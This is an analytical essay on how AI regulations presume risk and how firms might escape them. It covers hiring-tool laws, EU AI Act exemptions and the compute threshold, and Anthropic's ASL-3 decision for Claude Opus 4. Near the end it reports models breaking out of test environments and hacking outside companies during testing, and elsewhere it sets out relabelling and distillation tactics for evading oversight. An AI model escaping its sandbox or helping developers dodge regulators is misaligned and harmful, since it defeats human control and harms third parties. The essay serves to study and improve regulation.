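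The looser version fits how people work better, since few recruiters will write down an opinion before looking at a score on the same screen. But it is harder to check. An inspector can use a computer log to confirm that a recruiter's note came before the score, but cannot see how much weight the recruiter gave to each. An employer can also put "authority to decide" in a job description without changing how decisions are made.

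The department chose the looser version in its interim draft of October 2026, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby. Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, welcomes that choice on the Chamber's behalf but objects to the trigger. Crenshaw argues that the rule "penalizes accuracy" because a recruiter who carefully reads an application and agrees with the software would set off the presumption. Crenshaw would replace the consistency test with a direct look at whether a person independently reviewed the case.

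Agreement between a score and a decision is weak evidence that the score caused the decision. But an employer could rebut the presumption with the recruiter's notes, so a careful employer has to do little more than keep them. Without the consistency test, the attorney general would have to prove what a recruiter was thinking, and the employer holds nearly all the evidence about that. The presumption is most useful for applicants the software ranked so low that nobody read their applications, because the employer can't produce notes on them.

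An employer must give notice before using a tool, but it learns only afterwards whether an outcome is consistent with the tool's output. To skip the notice, an employer would have to be confident of rebutting the presumption for every applicant, and many will probably decide that posting a notice is easier. The attorney general must adopt some rules before the law takes effect but need not include this presumption.

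### What a silent decision leaves behind

A federal agency that rebuts the presumption must publish a summary of its decision, but a New York City employer that decides its hiring tool is not covered leaves nothing for anyone to inspect. Colorado's new law has nearly the same gap. Deployers must keep records for three years, but the law defines a deployer as a company that uses a covered tool, so an employer that believes its tool is not covered will also believe it does not have to keep records.

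The proposed presumption would partly close that gap without requiring any filing. An employer that kept no evidence of independent review could lose a case as a result, so even an employer that thinks the law doesn't cover it would have a reason to keep such evidence. The attorney general would still have to learn about the tool before asking for the evidence.

The difference in records makes it hard to compare how often people escape each rule. Federal agencies listed 110 rebuttals for 2025, but nobody can produce a comparable figure for New York. Counting only recorded cases would make the federal presumption look worse simply because agencies have to report theirs.

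The New York and Colorado laws can't settle whether a default to higher risk causes more relabelling, especially as Colorado's first law never took effect and its second has not yet done so. New York also differs from the federal government in ways unrelated to presumptions, since its law applies to private employers, who face fines and may have to publish embarrassing results. The New York evidence does support the narrower conclusion that coverage can depend on how a user describes a tool even when the law presumes nothing about its risk, so removing a default would not remove the temptation to relabel.

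Colorado may eventually provide better evidence. From January 2028, the attorney general must report each year how many enforcement actions the state has brought and how many companies it has given time to correct a violation. Those figures won't include employers that decided the law didn't apply to them, unless the attorney general looks for them.

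## The EU's list of high-risk AI uses and the way off it

Under the European Union's AI Act of 2024, a system is high-risk by default if its provider intends it for a use listed in Annex III, unless the provider finds that it qualifies for an exemption. New York City has no presumption about the risk of a hiring tool, and Colorado has only proposed one.

Annex III names particular uses in eight areas, including education, employment, law enforcement and access to public benefits. The list is exhaustive, though the European Commission, the EU's executive, can add to it. Until it does, a system with an unlisted use is not high-risk under Annex III, however dangerous it is. In this respect the Act is narrower than the US federal rule, under which an unlisted use can still be high-impact if it meets the definition. AI in a regulated product, such as a medical device, can be high-risk by a separate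 route, which lacks the exemption available for Annex III uses.

The provider of a high-risk system must manage its risks, train it on data that meet quality criteria, write technical documentation and design it so that people can oversee it. These duties don't apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them for Annex III systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. By October 2026 only one of the standards had appeared, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing that its research service updates. The classification rule starts on the same day as the duties, so no provider has had to claim an exemption, and there is no evidence yet of actual evasion.

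### Four ways out of the class

Under *Article 6*, in the European Commission's online edition of the Act, a listed system is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, "including by not materially influencing the outcome of decision making". This exception applies if the system meets at least one of four conditions, all concerning the task the provider intends it to perform. Most of the examples in the table come from the Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026).

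| Condition: the system is intended to | Hiring tool that qualifies | Similar tool that does not |
|---|---|---|
| Perform a narrow procedural task | Books interviews | Sorts applications into "useful" and "less useful" |
| Improve the result of a finished human activity | Flags contradictions in a recruiter's finished report | Reaches a different conclusion from the recruiter's |
| Detect patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing the human assessment unless a person properly reviews it | Looks for bias in anonymised hiring records | Evaluates the recruiters who made the decisions |
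| Perform a preparatory task for an assessment | Organises CVs in a searchable database | Scores CVs against the job description |

A system that profiles people can never leave the high-risk class. Profiling means automatically using personal data to evaluate something about a person, such as their reliability, health or performance at work. The presumption is conclusive for such a system, so the provider can only argue that the system doesn't profile anyone. A tool that looks for bias in anonymised records can therefore leave the class, unlike one that evaluates individual recruiters. Letting it leave would be justified, because anonymising the records changes what an employer can do to a recruiter with the results.

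Under the Commission's draft, a provider can exempt a system from the high-risk category by meeting one of the conditions in Article 6, even if some risk remains and without a separate assessment of that risk. The article could also be read as requiring the provider to show both that the risk is low and that a condition applies. To keep dangerous tools from being exempted, the Commission interprets the conditions narrowly and in light of the article's phrase about material influence.

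A market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces the Act, can therefore ask what a tool does, which is easier to establish than how likely it is to harm someone. But evidence of safety doesn't help a provider leave the high-risk class. The maker of a new medical device can leave the highest class by showing that the device's benefits outweigh its risks under suitable controls, but a CV-scoring tool would stay in the high-risk class even if a perfect trial found no bias. Its provider has no reason to gather evidence in order to leave, so any evidence has to come from the duties that apply within the class.

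### A CV-screening tool under the test

Suppose the firm in the invented rule wants to sell its hiring software in the EU. The software scores each CV against the job description, and an employer uses the scores to choose which 20 of 400 applicants to interview.

The firm first has to determine whether its product is an AI system, which the Act defines as one that infers from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions or recommendations. The software qualifies because the firm trained it on past hiring decisions. The firm then has to identify the product's intended purpose from its own instructions, sales materials and technical documentation. It says in its brochure that the software will find "your best 20 candidates". Annex III covers systems for filtering job applications and evaluating candidates, so the presumption applies.

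The firm's software meets none of the four conditions. A score is a judgement about an applicant, so producing one is more than a narrow procedural task. The software doesn't improve finished human work, because nobody has read the CVs yet, and it doesn't look for patterns in completed decisions. Its task isn't preparatory either, because the Commission excludes tools that produce a specific recommendation or evaluation of a case from that condition. Even if a condition did apply, the software would stay in the high-risk class because it uses personal data to predict how well people would do a job, which is profiling.

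The firm could redesign the software so that it only extracts job titles, dates and degrees from the CVs and stores them in a database for recruiters to search. The draft guidelines give such a database as an example of an exempt tool. The exemption would be justified, because recruiters would have to decide for themselves what to look for and whom to interview.

But the Commission also gives an example of a very similar tool that is high-risk. Recruiters enter criteria such as years of experience, and the tool searches CV databases and job sites and returns a shortlist. Suppose a recruiter types "five years of payroll work" into the redesigned software and receives 30 of the 400 CVs, with the closest matches first, which is also a shortlist. The draft doesn't explain where searching ends and shortlisting begins, so a provider could sell a ranking tool as a search tool. A sensible dividing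 line would be whether the software returns every CV that contains a stated fact or selects and ranks CVs by how closely they match.

### Relabelling under the draft guidelines

The Act required the European Commission to publish guidelines by 2 February 2026, but the Commission missed the deadline and published a draft on 19 May. Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act high risk classification 2026* reports that the Commission extended the consultation to 23 July and planned to adopt the final version by the end of the year. The guidelines won't be binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. But Addleshaw Goddard's *EU AI Act draft Commission guidelines classification high risk AI systems* predicts that they will carry weight with the national authorities that enforce the Act.

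Under the draft, a firm could not take a tool out of the high-risk class just by replacing the score of 82 with the words "high fit", because the Commission treats fit categories in the same way as scores and rankings. A credential check remains exempt if it reports only "confirmed" or "not confirmed" and leaves any problem for a person to follow up. The hospital that checks applicants against the register of nurses could therefore probably keep its tool outside the high-risk class.

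Under the draft, a firm also can't exempt a system just by writing into its contracts that a recruiter makes every decision, because a provider can't do so "simply by adding to it a requirement for human involvement". How people use the output matters only as evidence that the tool's task is procedural, preparatory or limited to improving finished work. One of the Commission's examples is a background-check tool that labels applicants as low, medium or high risk. The tool is high-risk even though a caseworker formally reviews the files, because the employer may set aside the ones labelled "high risk" before anyone opens them.

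US federal agencies have more discretion here, since they can argue that a tool is not a "principal basis" for a decision if officials check the evidence independently. The difference makes sense because an agency classifies its own use of a tool and can record what its staff do, whereas a European provider classifies its product before selling it and can't know how every customer's recruiters will use it. The EU approach disadvantages careful employers, because their tool is still high-risk even if their recruiters read all 400 applications and often overrule the score.

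A firm might have recruiters spend a few seconds marking each CV "yes" or "no" and then have software revise the marks, so that it can present the software as improving human work. The Commission accepts only changes that verify or refine the earlier result. If the software turned 50 "no" marks into "yes", it would change the applicants' position, and the exemption wouldn't apply.

It is harder to deal with a firm that splits its product. A firm could sell one program that scores CVs and another that sorts a list by score, and claim that each performs a narrow task. The Commission would assess the two together if the firm configured them for hiring, and would do the same with AI agents that work together towards a listed use. The law firm Freshfields describes the exception for genuinely separable components as limited. A program that only converts CVs into a standard format loses its exemption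 if it feeds a scoring program as part of the same system.

This works well when one firm sells both programs. If an employer connects programs from two unrelated firms, neither firm may have intended to supply a hiring system. The employer, which may know little about how either program works, could then legally become the provider, because anyone who changes a system's intended purpose so that it becomes high-risk takes on the provider's duties.

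Disclaimers can have the same effect. The maker of a general-purpose chatbot might state in its terms of service that customers must not use it for hiring. The European Commission considers this insufficient if the maker's examples or marketing promote that use. If the maker presents the chatbot as suitable for almost anything and doesn't consistently exclude high-risk uses, its intended purpose includes them. (The models on which such chatbots run have separate rules.)

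A chatbot maker that clearly excludes hiring in all its materials can probably stay outside the high-risk class, even if it suspects that some employers ignore the exclusion. An employer that sets up the chatbot to rank CVs would then become the provider and take on the provider's duties. Normally the original maker would have to give the employer documentation and technical access. Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force* points out that a maker doesn't have to do so if it has expressly specified that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. The exclusion may also reduce risk by discouraging employers from using the chatbot for hiring, but only if they read the terms and expect someone to check.

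### The provider decides first

The provider decides for itself whether its system qualifies for an exemption. Before selling the system, it must write an assessment explaining the intended purpose, why that purpose is on the list, which condition for exemption applies and why the system doesn't profile anyone. It must also register the system in an EU database, but it doesn't have to wait for anyone to approve the assessment.

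Authorities can ask to see the assessment. The European Commission's *Article 80* requires an authority to evaluate an exempted system if the authority has "sufficient reason" to think that the system is high-risk. So the provider formally has to show that it meets a condition, but the authority has to find grounds for doubt before the evaluation begins. For a CV tool, those grounds might come from a rejected applicant, but applicants rarely know which software an employer used. The database may be a better source, since authorities can use it to choose systems to check.

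In 2025 the Commission proposed to end the registration of exempted systems. Parliament and the member states' governments kept registration but shortened the form. Statewatch's *Annex II* reproduces the earlier wording, which required a short summary of the provider's grounds for the exemption and a list of the countries where the system was on sale. The 2026 amendment removed both requirements. An entry will still include a description of the system's intended purpose and the condition the provider relies on.

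Someone looking up a CV tool will therefore see that its provider considers it preparatory, but not why. Even the two-sentence explanations in the US federal lists contain more. The provider will still have the full assessment, but has to hand it over only when an authority asks. Leaving out the countries saves the provider very little work and makes it harder for, say, the Portuguese authority to find the exempted systems on sale in Portugal.

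The database will let people count exemptions by condition, which nobody can do for New York. But it won't include providers who decide that their product isn't intended for a listed use, since they have nothing to register. A firm that markets its CV tool as "document search" for offices might take that view. If more firms relabelled their products this way, the number of registered exemptions would fall.

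An authority that finds that a provider has misclassified a system must order the provider to comply and can set a deadline. The provider can be fined if it misses the deadline, or if the authority establishes that the provider misclassified the system "in order to circumvent" the requirements. A provider that makes an honest mistake and corrects it in time is not fined under this procedure.

That is fair to a small firm that misread a difficult rule, but it weakens deterrence. In the hiring model, a false rebuttal costs a quarter as much as the safeguards. If a provider that is caught only has to install the safeguards, falsely claiming an exemption saves money on average unless the authority catches more than 75% of false claims. No authority is likely to catch that many, so deterrence depends on fines for deliberate misclassification, which require proof of intent.

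The guidelines could make this easier. Once the Commission has published an example in which "high fit" and "low fit" labels make a tool high-risk, a firm that sells the same labels can hardly claim it misunderstood the rules. Secure Privacy advises providers whose classification contradicts the guidelines to keep a written justification. Where the draft guidelines are unclear, as they are on searchable databases, even a provider acting in bad faith could write a plausible one.

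### Avoiding the Act at other points

A firm might also try to reduce its duties by means other than the four conditions. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian, 2025) groups strategies for what it calls "avoision", conduct on the line between lawful avoidance and unlawful evasion, into three tiers according to how far the Act reaches a firm's activities. In the first, the firm tries to stay outside the Act's scope. In the second, it seeks an exemption from some provisions, and in the third, it tries to stay out of a category with closer scrutiny. In each tier, a firm can change how it organises its business or how it builds its technology. Misusing one of the four conditions to leave the high-risk class seems to belong mainly in the third tier.

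A firm might leave the Act's scope by replacing its AI with fixed rules. In an invented example, a firm runs 10,000 old CVs through its scoring software and works out a points table that ranks them in nearly the same order. The table might give 3 points for each year of experience and subtract 4 for a gap in employment. The firm then sells only the table, built into a simple program. A program that applies fixed rules written by a person may not count as AI under the Act. Yet applicants would get almost the same results as before, including any bias the original software had learned. The risk would fall a little, because anyone could now read the table and object to the 4-point penalty for a gap, which may affect parents who stayed at home with a child.

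Firms can also use the Act's grace period to avoid the duties in the second tier. The high-risk duties apply to a system already on the market before the start date only if its design later changes significantly. The 2026 amendment makes clear that having one unit on the market by then is enough to exempt later units of the same design. If a firm lawfully sells a single copy of its CV software in November 2027, it can keep selling the same version for years without meeting the duties. Software intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case.

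Selling the first copy early would be lawful avoidance. If the firm retrained the software on new data in 2029, changed most of its rankings and called this routine maintenance, it would be evading the Act. Many updates fall between these cases, and an honest engineer could describe them as maintenance or as a substantial redesign. The rule also discourages some useful changes, since a firm that substantially redesigns its scoring to remove a bias may bring the whole product under the high-risk duties. The 16-month postponement gives firms more time to put products on the market under the grace period. When the United States began to require proof that drugs work, it at least reviewed the drugs already on sale, though slowly.

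A taxonomy can help legislators find weaknesses, but it can't be used to predict how often firms will exploit each one. Researchers could prepare to measure this by saving the sales pages and manuals of recruitment tools before December 2027. If a tool that "ranks your applicants" in 2026 becomes one that "organises your applications" in 2028, researchers with a working copy of the first version could run the same CVs through both. Identical rankings would be strong evidence of relabelling.

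### Harmless tools that cannot leave

Some critics make the opposite complaint, that the Act classes too many harmless systems as high-risk. Legislators accepted a version of this complaint for AI in regulated products. The 2026 amendment narrowed the definition of a safety component because the old one risked making the high-risk class broader than the danger justified. A feature that only adds convenience or improves performance now generally falls outside the definition, unless its failure would endanger someone. The amendment did not change the four conditions for Annex III systems.

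Suppose a small theatre that hires two ushers a year uses software to grade a short written answer from each applicant. The manager then interviews everyone who applies, and the grade has almost no effect on who gets the job. The software is still high-risk because its provider sells it for evaluating candidates. The theatre's own practice doesn't change that intended purpose, and none of the four conditions covers a tool that grades people.

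For tools like this, the Act resembles the rule in the hiring model that allows no rebuttals. That rule was better if at least 4 of the 10 harmful tools would have escaped when rebuttals were allowed. That many could quite possibly escape if scoring tools were allowed off the high-risk list, because providers judge their own exemptions and authorities need a reason to check them. Keeping scoring tools on the list is therefore defensible. The argument is weaker for a small provider if the duties cost far more than the safeguards in the model, because the provider might withdraw a harmless tool.

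Uncertainty about whether a tool is high-risk can also be a problem for providers. The Commission writes that a tool that helps draft job descriptions is on the list if it substantively affects applicants' prospects. In its example, a tool is exempt if a recruiter supplies the required skills and qualifications and the tool only writes the text, but high-risk if it chooses the qualifications itself. This distinction matches the risk fairly well, since an unnecessary requirement of ten years' experience can exclude people before anyone reads a CV. But many writing assistants will do either, depending on what the recruiter types, and their providers have to choose one classification before sale.

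The Commission can add a condition if there is "concrete and reliable evidence" that some listed systems pose no significant risk, and it must delete one if similar evidence shows that deletion is necessary to maintain protection. Providers of harmless tools would have to supply much of the evidence for a new condition, but each would have little reason to pay for it, because the condition would help its competitors just as much. A new condition couldn't exempt CV-scoring tools, because the Commission can't use this power for systems that profile people. To exempt those tools, the Commission would have to change the recruitment entry in Annex III, or Parliament and the member states' governments would have to amend the Act.

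## The EU's computing threshold for the largest models

The provider of a CV tool can decide for itself that the tool is exempt from the AI Act's high-risk duties, but a company that trains one of the largest general-purpose models, which other firms can build into many different products, has to persuade the European Commission that an exemption is justified. The trigger also depends less on wording, because Annex III covers a tool based on the use its provider intends, while the rule for large models is based on how much computation was used to train them.

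Under Article 51, a general-purpose model is classed as one "with systemic risk" if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning ones that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model has them if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, such as multiplying two numbers. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) assume that an H100, a common chip in AI data centres, performs about 500 trillion useful operations a second. At that speed, 10,000 of these chips would reach the threshold in about 23 days.

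The provider of a model in this class must test it, including by trying to make it misbehave. The provider must also assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model against theft.

### Notifying the Commission and arguing back

A provider has to notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that its model has crossed the threshold or will cross it. If a company decides in January to train a model with 1.2 × 10^25 operations, starting in March, it has to notify the Commission within two weeks of that decision, before the model exists.

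Under *Article 52* in the European Commission's online edition of the Act, the company may submit arguments with this notification that its model "exceptionally" poses no systemic risk. The Commission must reject the arguments if they are not well enough supported and do not demonstrate this. The company therefore has the duty both to produce evidence and to persuade.

| | Listed use in Annex III | More than 10^25 training operations |
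|---|---|---|
| Test for rebuttal | The system meets one of four conditions about its task | The model is not among the most advanced, or poses no systemic risk for another reason |
| Who decides | The provider | The Commission |
| Duties before anyone reviews the claim | None beyond documenting and registering it | All the duties of the class |
| If the claim fails | The provider must comply, and pays a fine if it misclassified the system on purpose or misses the deadline | The duties have applied since the model entered the class |

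The duties apply while the Commission considers the company's arguments, so a weak rebuttal doesn't delay them. By contrast, the maker of a drug with accelerated approval keeps earning money from it while its confirmatory trial is late.

### What a rebuttal has to show

Most rebuttals would have to show that the model is less capable than its training suggests. The European Commission expects test results, or forecasts of them if training isn't finished, and strongly advises providers to add details such as the model's size, its training data and the tools it will use. The company planning its run in January could train several small models, measure how their scores rise with size, and use the trend to predict the larger model's scores. Such forecasts can be wrong, so a company whose rebuttal succeeded has to notify the Commission again if the facts change substantially, and the Commission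 can reverse its decision.

The standard of proof is unclear. The guidelines require arguments "manifestly calling into question" the presumption. "Manifestly" suggests a slight doubt is not enough, but calling something into question takes less than disproving it. The Commission's first decisions on rebuttals would show how it interprets the phrase, if it publishes them.

A company can also admit that its model is among the most capable but argue that it poses no systemic risk. The Commission won't accept safeguards as a reason, so a model trained to refuse requests for malicious software stays in the class. By contrast, the maker of a new medical device can point to controls that make it safe enough for a lower class. The stricter approach makes sense for AI models because users may find ways around a refusal, and the provider is required to keep checking only if its model is in the class.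 It also means that very few models could leave the class on this ground.

So a company that wants its model out of the class will usually have to say that the model is not one of the best. Few companies will want customers to hear that about their main product. The Commission can also compare the scores in a rebuttal with the ones in the company's advertising, and the company would have to explain a large difference.

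The provider still chooses much of the evidence. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs'*, argues that the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, works with definitions that companies partly set themselves, and that it can't see decisions such as when to stop testing. This is too pessimistic about the classification itself, since the Act sets the threshold and the Commission rules on each rebuttal, but it is a fair worry about the test results. A company can stop testing as soon as its model has failed ten hard problems and honestly report a low score, even though the model might have solved them with a better prompt.

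The level of ability that the Commission counts as "the most advanced models" also changes over time, so a model released three years from now may fall outside the class even if it is as capable as one that would be inside it today. If today's model could help someone break into a hospital's computers, the later one could too. The hospital might have better defences by then, but the rule doesn't take that into account.

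### Counting the operations

For many language models, the number of operations used in training is roughly 6 times the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) times the number of tokens (the words and parts of words it trained on). One model in the guidelines has 3.8 billion parameters and trained on 3.3 trillion tokens, which comes to 7.5 × 10^22 operations. It would have needed 133 times as many operations to reach the threshold.

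Meta's Llama 3.1, which anyone could download from July 2024, is a much larger model. Its biggest version has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion ≈ 3.8 × 10^25

That is almost four times the threshold. Since the model was on sale or free to download before 2 August 2025, its provider has until 2 August 2027 to comply.

A company can't lower this number by changing its brochure or terms of use. It also can't easily hide 10,000 chips, because others supplied the chips and the electricity. But the Commission normally gets the figure from the company. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarises an open letter in which the AI researcher Stuart Russell and other signatories complain that the strictest duties rest on companies' own declarations. They ask the EU to develop the means to check those declarations, including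 the computing figures.

The total also depends on what a company has to include:

| Counts towards the threshold | Does not have to count |
|---|---|
| The main training run and later fine-tuning | Tests of the model, such as attempts to misuse it |
| Generating private training text, even if the company throws most of it away | Generating training text that anyone can access |
| Training other models whose parameters the company merged into this one | Training a larger model that this one learned to imitate |
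| Any other computing that directly changed the parameters | Failed experiments that only taught the researchers something |

Providers may use any estimation method they believe is accurate to within 30%. A company could therefore report 8 × 10^24 in good faith for a model that took 1.04 × 10^25 and belongs in the class. This margin matters only near the threshold, but companies decide how large their training runs are and can deliberately stay close to it.

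### Staying below the line

Distillation, which means training one model to imitate another, gives companies more room to stay under the threshold. A company trains a large "parent" model, uses it to generate text, and trains a smaller "student" model on that text. The computation used to train the parent doesn't count towards the student's total.

Suppose the parent has 400 billion parameters and writes 10 trillion tokens. Writing takes about 2 operations per parameter for each token, a third of what training takes, so the text requires 8 × 10^24 operations. Training a student with 100 billion parameters on it takes another 6 × 10^24, which brings the total to 1.4 × 10^25, over the threshold. If the company published the text, it could leave out the operations used to write it, and the same student would count as 6 × 10^24. Publishing would give competitors valuable training data, so few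 companies would do it for this reason alone. A cheaper way to stay under the threshold is to have the parent write only 4 trillion tokens and take the rest from the web, for a total of 9.2 × 10^24.

A student that is clearly weaker than the best models belongs outside the class, but if it is nearly as good as its parent, the company has avoided the threshold without reducing the risk. The European Commission might respond that the student isn't a separate model. It treats everything a provider develops from one large training run as the same model, and it mentions distillation as one technique that makes models hard to tell apart. But this student has a large training run of its own, and the Commission doesn't explain in its guidelines how to treat it.

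A threshold can also miss dangerous models when nobody is trying to avoid it. If better methods halved the computing needed for a given ability every year, a company could match a 2024 model trained with 4 × 10^25 operations by using 10^25 in 2026, or 5 × 10^24 in 2027. The computing used in the research that led to those methods wouldn't count toward the threshold, since it improved the model only through what people learned.

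Computing done while people use the model doesn't count either, because the total covers only work done before release. A company might have its model write 100 solutions to a programming problem, run them all, and return the one that works. This gives the customer a more capable product without any more training.

The threshold also catches a growing number of models that are not especially advanced. If the best models took 10^27 operations to train, a model that took 1.2 × 10^25 would have used about 1% as much computing and would probably be well behind them. Its provider would still have to notify the European Commission and argue its case. The Commission accepts that it must adjust the threshold when technology requires it. Raising the threshold would spare these providers but miss more of the small, efficient models, and lowering it would do the reverse. To reduce both errors, the Commission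 needs better evidence about what models can do, and the Act lets it add benchmarks and other indicators to the rule.

A company could also argue that its model is not general-purpose. The European Commission gives examples of models for playing chess, forecasting weather and transcribing speech that fall outside these rules even with a great deal of training. It is easy to test whether a model can do other things. But a specialised model can be dangerous too, and one that only designed proteins could avoid this class whatever its size.

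### When someone else changes the model

If the original provider keeps training its model, the additional computing counts toward the same model's total, even if the provider gives the next version a new name. A different company that modifies the model becomes the provider of a new model only if the change is significant. Under the test suggested in the guidelines, a change is significant if it took more than a third as much computing as the original training. If the original model had systemic risk, the law presumes that the new one does too.

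A third of the computation used to train the largest Llama 3.1 model is about 1.3 × 10^25 operations. Training the model further on a billion tokens takes roughly 5,000 times fewer operations, and could be more than enough to teach it to stop refusing dangerous requests. A company that did this would not normally become a provider. The Commission says that few modifications currently meet the one-third threshold and describes it as mainly forward-looking. The threshold is only an indication, so the Commission could still decide that a smaller modification changed the risk significantly, but it would have to discover the modification first.

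The test also leaves a gap just below the threshold. Suppose a provider announces that it trained a model with 8 × 10^24 operations, and another company adds 2.5 × 10^24. The total of 1.05 × 10^25 would trigger the presumption of high-impact capabilities. But it isn't clear that either company would have to notify the Commission, because the first did not train the model past the threshold and the second added only 31% of the original amount, which is too little to make it a provider under the test.

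### Designation below the threshold

The Commission can also add a model below 10^25 operations to the class if it concludes that the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models. The criteria include the model's size, training data and number of registered users. The burden of proof for these models is therefore on the regulator, as it is when the FDA wants to remove a supplement from sale.

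In June 2026 the European Commission appointed a scientific panel of 60 outside experts, whose work includes model classification (*AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support*, 2026). *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* explains that if a majority of the panel votes to issue an alert about a model, the Commission can demand documents, run its own tests and designate the model. Such an alert would pose the greatest risk to a company that had distilled a powerful student model using just under the threshold amount of computing.

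The provider of a designated model can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new reasons, and again six months after a refusal. Article 52 gives no such right to a provider whose model entered the class by crossing the threshold. That provider presents its arguments when it notifies the Commission, when it may know least about its model.

The Commission has been able to rule on rebuttals and designate models since 2 August 2025. Since 2 August 2026 it has also been able to impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with €10 billion in annual turnover could be fined up to €300 million for failing to notify the Commission.

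Outsiders can't yet tell how companies have responded. Article 52 requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk, but the Commission doesn't seem to have done so by early December 2026, and it has not released figures for notifications, rebuttals or designations. Even a complete list would leave out models whose providers had successfully rebutted the presumption. Article 52 doesn't require the Commission to name those models, so researchers might never be able to count the rebuttals the way they can count the 110 by US federal agencies.

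### Does the Act cover testing before release?

The first serious dispute under these rules is about where a model was when it did harm. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Days later Anthropic said that its Claude models had hacked three companies during cybersecurity tests. Euronext reported that both companies had told the Commission before the news became public.

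Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that the companies also handed over documents voluntarily, but that the AI Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests for information. In November, Uuk reports, the Commission asked for more information, including the number of incidents and changes to the companies' safety practices. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, cites a Bloomberg report that formal proceedings could open in December or January. The Commission's spokesperson said only that the Commission was assessing the replies.

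Some lawyers doubt that the Act applies, because both incidents happened during testing. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) discusses two relevant exemptions. The first covers models that a provider developed and uses solely for scientific research. It is narrow, because a company that plans to sell a model has another purpose. The second covers "any research, testing or development activity" before a model goes on the market, which seems much closer to what the two companies were doing. This second exemption helps them less if any of the models were already on sale.

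The Commission can reasonably reply that the Act applies to models before their release, since providers must notify it before training is complete. It also takes a model's life to begin with its main training run and expects the provider to assess risks from then on. Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, likewise said in *Remarks by Executive Vice-President Virkkunen on the Action plan on Cybersecurity* that companies must evaluate advanced models before putting them on the EU market. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research.

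Both positions can be partly right. The exemption may mean that the Commission can't supervise an experiment itself, but that a company that later sells the model must show that it assessed the risks properly, including what happened in its own tests. On that reading, a company that never released the model would not have to show this, even though the attack on Hugging Face would be the same. The guidelines are not binding, so the EU's Court of Justice would have to settle the question.

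The answer also affects how easily companies can relabel what they do. Suppose a company trains a model with 5 × 10^25 operations, notifies the Commission, and then spends a year using it to write the software behind its public chatbot. The company could call this research, but the guidelines count a model as being on the market if a company uses it internally for work that is "essential" to a product or service it offers to others. The company could then argue that the model was useful but not essential, because its engineers would have written the software anyway, only more slowly. Its duties may therefore depend on how it describes the work, even though nobody disputes the number of operations.

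## AI developers that add safeguards when they cannot rule out danger

The AI Act presumes that a model is highly capable if its training used enough computing power. Some developers presume something similar about their own models. If tests cannot rule out a dangerous ability, they release the model with the safeguards it would need if it had that ability. Anthropic did this in May 2025 with Claude Opus 4, and OpenAI did it two months later with ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web and run programs for its user.

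These rules come from safety frameworks, in which a company says which abilities it would consider dangerous and how it would respond. According to *The Conscience Fallacy* (Singhal, 2026), the leading developers' frameworks, including Google DeepMind's, set thresholds for ability and commit the company to safeguards once a model crosses one. That commitment doesn't settle what the company must do when it can't tell whether a model has crossed a threshold. Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 Protections* describes a policy that also required the stronger safeguards if the company had not yet determined that the model was "sufficiently far below" the threshold. Inside Anthropic, the burden of proof therefore fell on whoever wanted to release a model with fewer safeguards.

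### Claude Opus 4

A model would reach the threshold if it could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to obtain and use a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* then in force let the company release a model under its ordinary safeguards, AI Safety Level 2, if the model was far enough below the threshold. Otherwise the model needed the stronger Level 3 safeguards.

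In its system card for Claude 4, the report published with the model, Anthropic distinguishes tests that can show a model lacks an ability from tests that can show it has one. A model that fails a fairly easy test almost certainly can't do the harder real task. But Anthropic concludes that a model has the ability only if it consistently succeeds at something close to the real task. If a model's results fall in between, Anthropic's treatment of it depends on the presumption.

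In the trial closest to the real danger, groups of 8 to 10 people spent up to two days writing a plan to acquire a biological weapon. One group had only the internet, while others could also use a Claude model without its safeguards. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans. People without Claude averaged 25%, and people with Opus 4 averaged 63%, which is 2.53 times as high. Anthropic had decided that a ratio of up to 2.8 would keep the risk acceptable and that 5 or more would add significant risk.

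Opus 4 was under the lower limit, but Anthropic considered the result too close to rule out the danger. That was sensible, because the trial had so few people. Both averages had a margin of 13 points either way, so the ratio could plausibly have been as low as 1.3 (50% against 38%) or as high as 6.3 (76% against 12%). The trial also could not have put Opus 4 over the upper limit, because with the control group at 25%, even perfect plans would have given a ratio of only 4.

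| Test | What Anthropic was looking for | Opus 4 | Sonnet 4, a less capable model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing a weapons plan | Up to 2.8 times the control group's score is acceptable, 5 times is not | 2.53 times | 1.70 times |
| Two long virology tasks | Below 50% rules the ability out, above 80% rules it in | 83% and 72% | 55% and 64% |
| 33 questions on biological weapons | Matching or beating experts on more than 80% of them | 17 of 33 | 17 of 33 |
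| Virology questions with images | Matching the experts' average of 22.1% | Above | Above |

Sonnet 4 stayed at Level 2, although neither of its virology scores was low enough to rule the ability out. The image questions could no longer rule it out because Anthropic's previous model had already beaten human experts on them. Anthropic relied on the results as a whole and on Deloitte's experts, who found Sonnet 4 clearly less capable than Opus 4. Even with the presumption, then, the company still had to judge which results mattered.

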